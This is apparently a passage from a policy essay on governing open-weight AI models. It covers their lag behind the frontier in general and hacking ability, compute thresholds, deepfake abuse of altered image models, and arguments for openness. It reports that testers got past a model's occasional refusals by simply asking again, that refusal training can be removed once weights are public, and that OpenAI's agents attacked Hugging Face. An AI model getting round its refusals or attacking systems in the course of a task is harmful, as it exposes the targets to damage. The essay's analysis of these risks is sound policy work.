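Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between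 OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random selections of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average delay would be six months.

Even six months may be too low. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve results on public ones. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. Kokotajlo guesses that companies announce a leading capability three to nine months after it first exists. If he is right, open models that are four months behind public models are seven to 13 months behind the models inside companies.

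An authority will usually care more about whether an open model can do one particular dangerous thing than about its average over many subjects. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before, and V4-Pro matched one from five months before. AISI also ran the models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

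The simulated network had no human defenders, and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results do not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-defended company. AISI also says it cannot predict when open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Later tests suggest that the gap in hacking did not keep shrinking. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 in October matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin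 at exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser.

The delay also depends on when it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the delay from the date a closed model first reached each new open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the delay had grown to 93 days. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

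AISI describes the delay of four to seven months as time for defenders to prepare, but that is not long for a government. The European Commission took ten months to designate ChatGPT after OpenAI published a user count far above the threshold.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little once others have its weights, because they can often undo the training easily. AISI's testers did not need to undo it in V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task, because they could just ask again. At list prices, one attack run through the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

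### What fits on a home computer

The best open models are much too big for a home computer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for running it. In servers that draw 10.2 kW for every eight chips, 64 chips would need about 82 kW. Few individuals have such a machine, but it draws less than a thousandth of the 100 MW at which Epoch starts looking for data centres. People can also rent the chips, in which case the cloud company at least knows who is paying.

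Epoch AI measured in August 2025 how long frontier performance takes to reach a single gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The card's memory limits the size of the model. It holds 29.8 gibibytes (GiB, a unit slightly larger than a gigabyte), and a compressed model needs about 0.54 bytes per weight. For a model with 40 billion weights, Epoch's sum comes to

20.1 GiB for the weights + 6.6 GiB for the text in progress + 2 GiB for other software = 28.7 GiB

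which just fits. Epoch then drew one trend line through the best models small enough for such cards and another through the best models of any size, and measured the average distance between them.

| Test | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions on academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
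| LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

Developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so Epoch thinks the delay in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, because voters there ask their own questions. The calculation also assumes fairly short texts. A model that reasons at length may write 20,000 word fragments, which take up 15 GiB of memory instead of 6.6 GiB. The card would then have room for only about 25 billion weights.

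Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, includes no newer edition of this measurement. Mozilla's figures from September 2026 suggest that small models may now be further behind. The best open model of any size scored three points below the leading closed one on the Artificial Analysis index. Mozilla's chart puts the best open model that fits on one server 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip 23 points below. That chip is not necessarily a gaming card. Inkling-Small, one of the small models in the report, needs 180 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre chip, almost six times what the RTX 5090 has.

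The objection that capable systems soon run on machines nobody tracks is therefore right about the trend, but it does not specify how soon or on which machines. A small company with one or a few servers can run something close to the best open models. The models that a person could run on a gaming computer were six to 12 months behind the frontier in 2025 and may be further behind now. Neither delay gives lasting protection against a capability that is already dangerous, because the capability does not become safer as newer models appear.

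### A fixed threshold when training gets more efficient

Rules that depend on training compute weaken as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *r* years. The table applies this formula to a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, the threshold in the American state laws. It also shows how long it would take for that requirement to fall to 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the compute volunteers used to train Covenant-72B over the internet.

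| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is enough | Time until a run like Covenant-72B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.9 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |

The lowest rate is the best supported. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 95% confidence interval is five to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, so 6-fold is slightly beyond the fast end. At the slow end, the tenfold fall would take almost four years. They measured performance by how well models predict text, and the compute needed to reach a dangerous skill might fall at a different rate.

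The 60-fold rate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a quick analysis that he warned might contain major mistakes. He asked how little compute later developers need to reach a level somebody has already reached. That is the right question for a threshold, but one rough analysis is a weak basis for a law.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. This figure is better known than the rates above and easy to mistake for one of them, but it refers to the price of running a finished model. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition between sellers.

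Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show that the compute thresholds already miss some of the best open ones. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which matched the hacking skills of a leading closed model from five months earlier, took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. That is clearly below the American threshold, at about a tenth of it. It is also just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure the model falls below that one.

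Comparing two models can make the erosion look faster than Scher's estimate. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier, and used about 1/86 of the training compute. But GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and beat it with about an eighth of the compute, so much of the difference must come from differences between companies rather than progress over time. A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, and the compute used to train the stronger model doesn't count towards the new model's total. If Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right, the American threshold would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, the better model.

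*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a good reply to critics of compute thresholds. Better methods let small developers reach today's capabilities, but the developers with the most compute use the same methods to go further. The largest developers will therefore usually be the first to find dangerous capabilities, and a rule that covers these developers gives society some warning before those capabilities spread.

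That justifies using a threshold to find the frontier, even if it misses an unusually efficient model such as GPT-5. But for the threshold to keep matching the same level of danger, lawmakers would have to lower it as methods improved. With a 3-fold improvement each year, it would fall to about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP after five years. The rule would then cover Covenant-72B and many ordinary projects, most of them harmless, and the authority would again have to search for small developers.

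### Image models that anyone can alter

Most of the evidence about open language models concerns what people could do with them, but people have already used open image models to cause harm. In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The model quickly became famous, and people began altering copies of it to produce sexual images of real people.

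*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports that two public repositories, Hugging Face and Civitai, hosted almost 35,000 altered model versions that imitate identifiable people. Women were the targets of 96% of them, and many descriptions signalled that the purpose was to make intimate images without consent. People had downloaded these versions almost 15 million times since late 2022, an average of about 430 times each. The download figures do not show how many people used the files or how many pictures they made, and the count excludes versions kept private or shared elsewhere.

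Adapting an openly released image model to make deepfakes of a particular person is easy. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, can do this with 20 pictures of the victim, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which some gaming cards have.

Heavy public use alone does not make an AI system governable. Stable Diffusion was hard to correct even though its developer was known, millions of people used it, and journalists wrote about its abuse for years. Stability AI removed explicit pictures from the training data for version 2, but many users disliked the new version and stayed with 1.5. In August 2024 Runway, the company that had released version 1.5, took it off Hugging Face, but other people had already posted copies.

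X, by contrast, restricted Grok for everyone about two weeks after the outcry began, though the restrictions were imperfect. Grok and Stability AI's model were notorious for the same kind of abuse, so comparing them isolates the effect of having a single operator unusually well. Public attention put pressure on both companies, but Stability AI could change only the next version of its model.

### Repositories, app shops and payment firms

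Without an operator, an authority can still turn to the companies that help people find altered models, or sell access to them.

Repositories hosted the 35,000 altered models counted in *Deepfakes on Demand* even though the models broke their terms of service. Financial pressure led Civitai to ban models of real people in May 2025, after payment companies had pressed it over its content and its card processor had cut it off. The technology news site 404 Media (2025) reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face by July. The two counts used different methods, so they don't show that the other 30,000 disappeared. But the ban probably prevented some abuse, because a casual user would have had a harder time finding a particular person's model.

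App stores have the same power over "nudify" apps, which turn photographs of people into fake nudes for users who could not set up a model themselves. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found 55 of them in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, although both companies' rules forbid such apps. Apple removed 28 after the group contacted it. The companies could evidently act within days but had either not looked hard enough or not wanted to.

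Websites that sell the same service depend on hosting companies. In 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 such sites and found that 62 used services from Amazon or Cloudflare. San Francisco's city attorney also sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024, and by June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California.

The law can also target what people do with the images. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The act applies equally to images made with Grok and with an altered copy of Stable Diffusion. However, the victim has to find the image first, and the act does not cover an image that its maker never shares or threatens to share.

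These measures work best against popular and commercial misuse. Someone who wants many customers has to advertise, take payments and appear in search results, and authorities can approach the companies that provide these services. In this limited sense, public use makes even an open-weight model easier to govern. The measures don't affect someone who has already saved a copy and uses it at home. Discouraging nine out of ten casual users could still prevent much of the harm from sexual images, but it would do little to reduce the danger if the tenth could design a pathogen.

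Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no single decision can affect every copy, so governments could test models before release. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking ability of some frontier models, but it covers only closed ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Howard's case for openness

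In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, opposed proposals to license the developers of powerful models. He argued that governments would do more harm than good by restricting who may develop and release models. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it, and concluded that rules should apply to particular uses. He also thought that licensing would leave full access to a few companies and governments, which would have enormous power over everyone else if the models became as powerful as supporters of licensing feared. He thought wide access would let far more people study the models, notice dangers and build defences.

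The argument about scrutiny holds up well. *Deepfakes on Demand* could count the altered models because the repositories were open to anyone, whereas outsiders had to estimate Grok's output from a sample. AISI itself does safety research that requires access to weights. It also lists as a benefit that the provider of an open model cannot change or withdraw it once people rely on it. This would protect users from a loss like that of GPT-4o, but it also means a regulator cannot make the provider fix or recall a harmful model.

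The evidence on defence is mixed. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, calls this overstated in a reply quoted by The Next Web. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

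An experiment by Epoch AI in October supports Papadatos's point about speed. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Users remained exposed until they installed the fixes. A company can shorten that period by delivering fixes sooner, but it can't make every hospital install them.

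There is little sign so far of a wave of successful attacks on ordinary people. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents. But three months is a short time, and people may not know that their employer or bank has been hacked.

Howard's proposal to regulate uses is strongest when a victim can complain and the police can find the culprit. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is such a rule, and it does not require anyone to track graphics cards. Punishing the user afterwards is not enough for a disaster that kills thousands of people. Scherer conceded the same weakness in his liability scheme.

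Howard's warning about concentrated power looks more justified after 2026 than it did in 2023. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a company that keeps its best models closed, and Hugging Face defended itself with an open model. Yet publishing weights spreads power less evenly than Howard hoped, because open models arrive months after closed ones and the best of them need more chips than most people will ever own.
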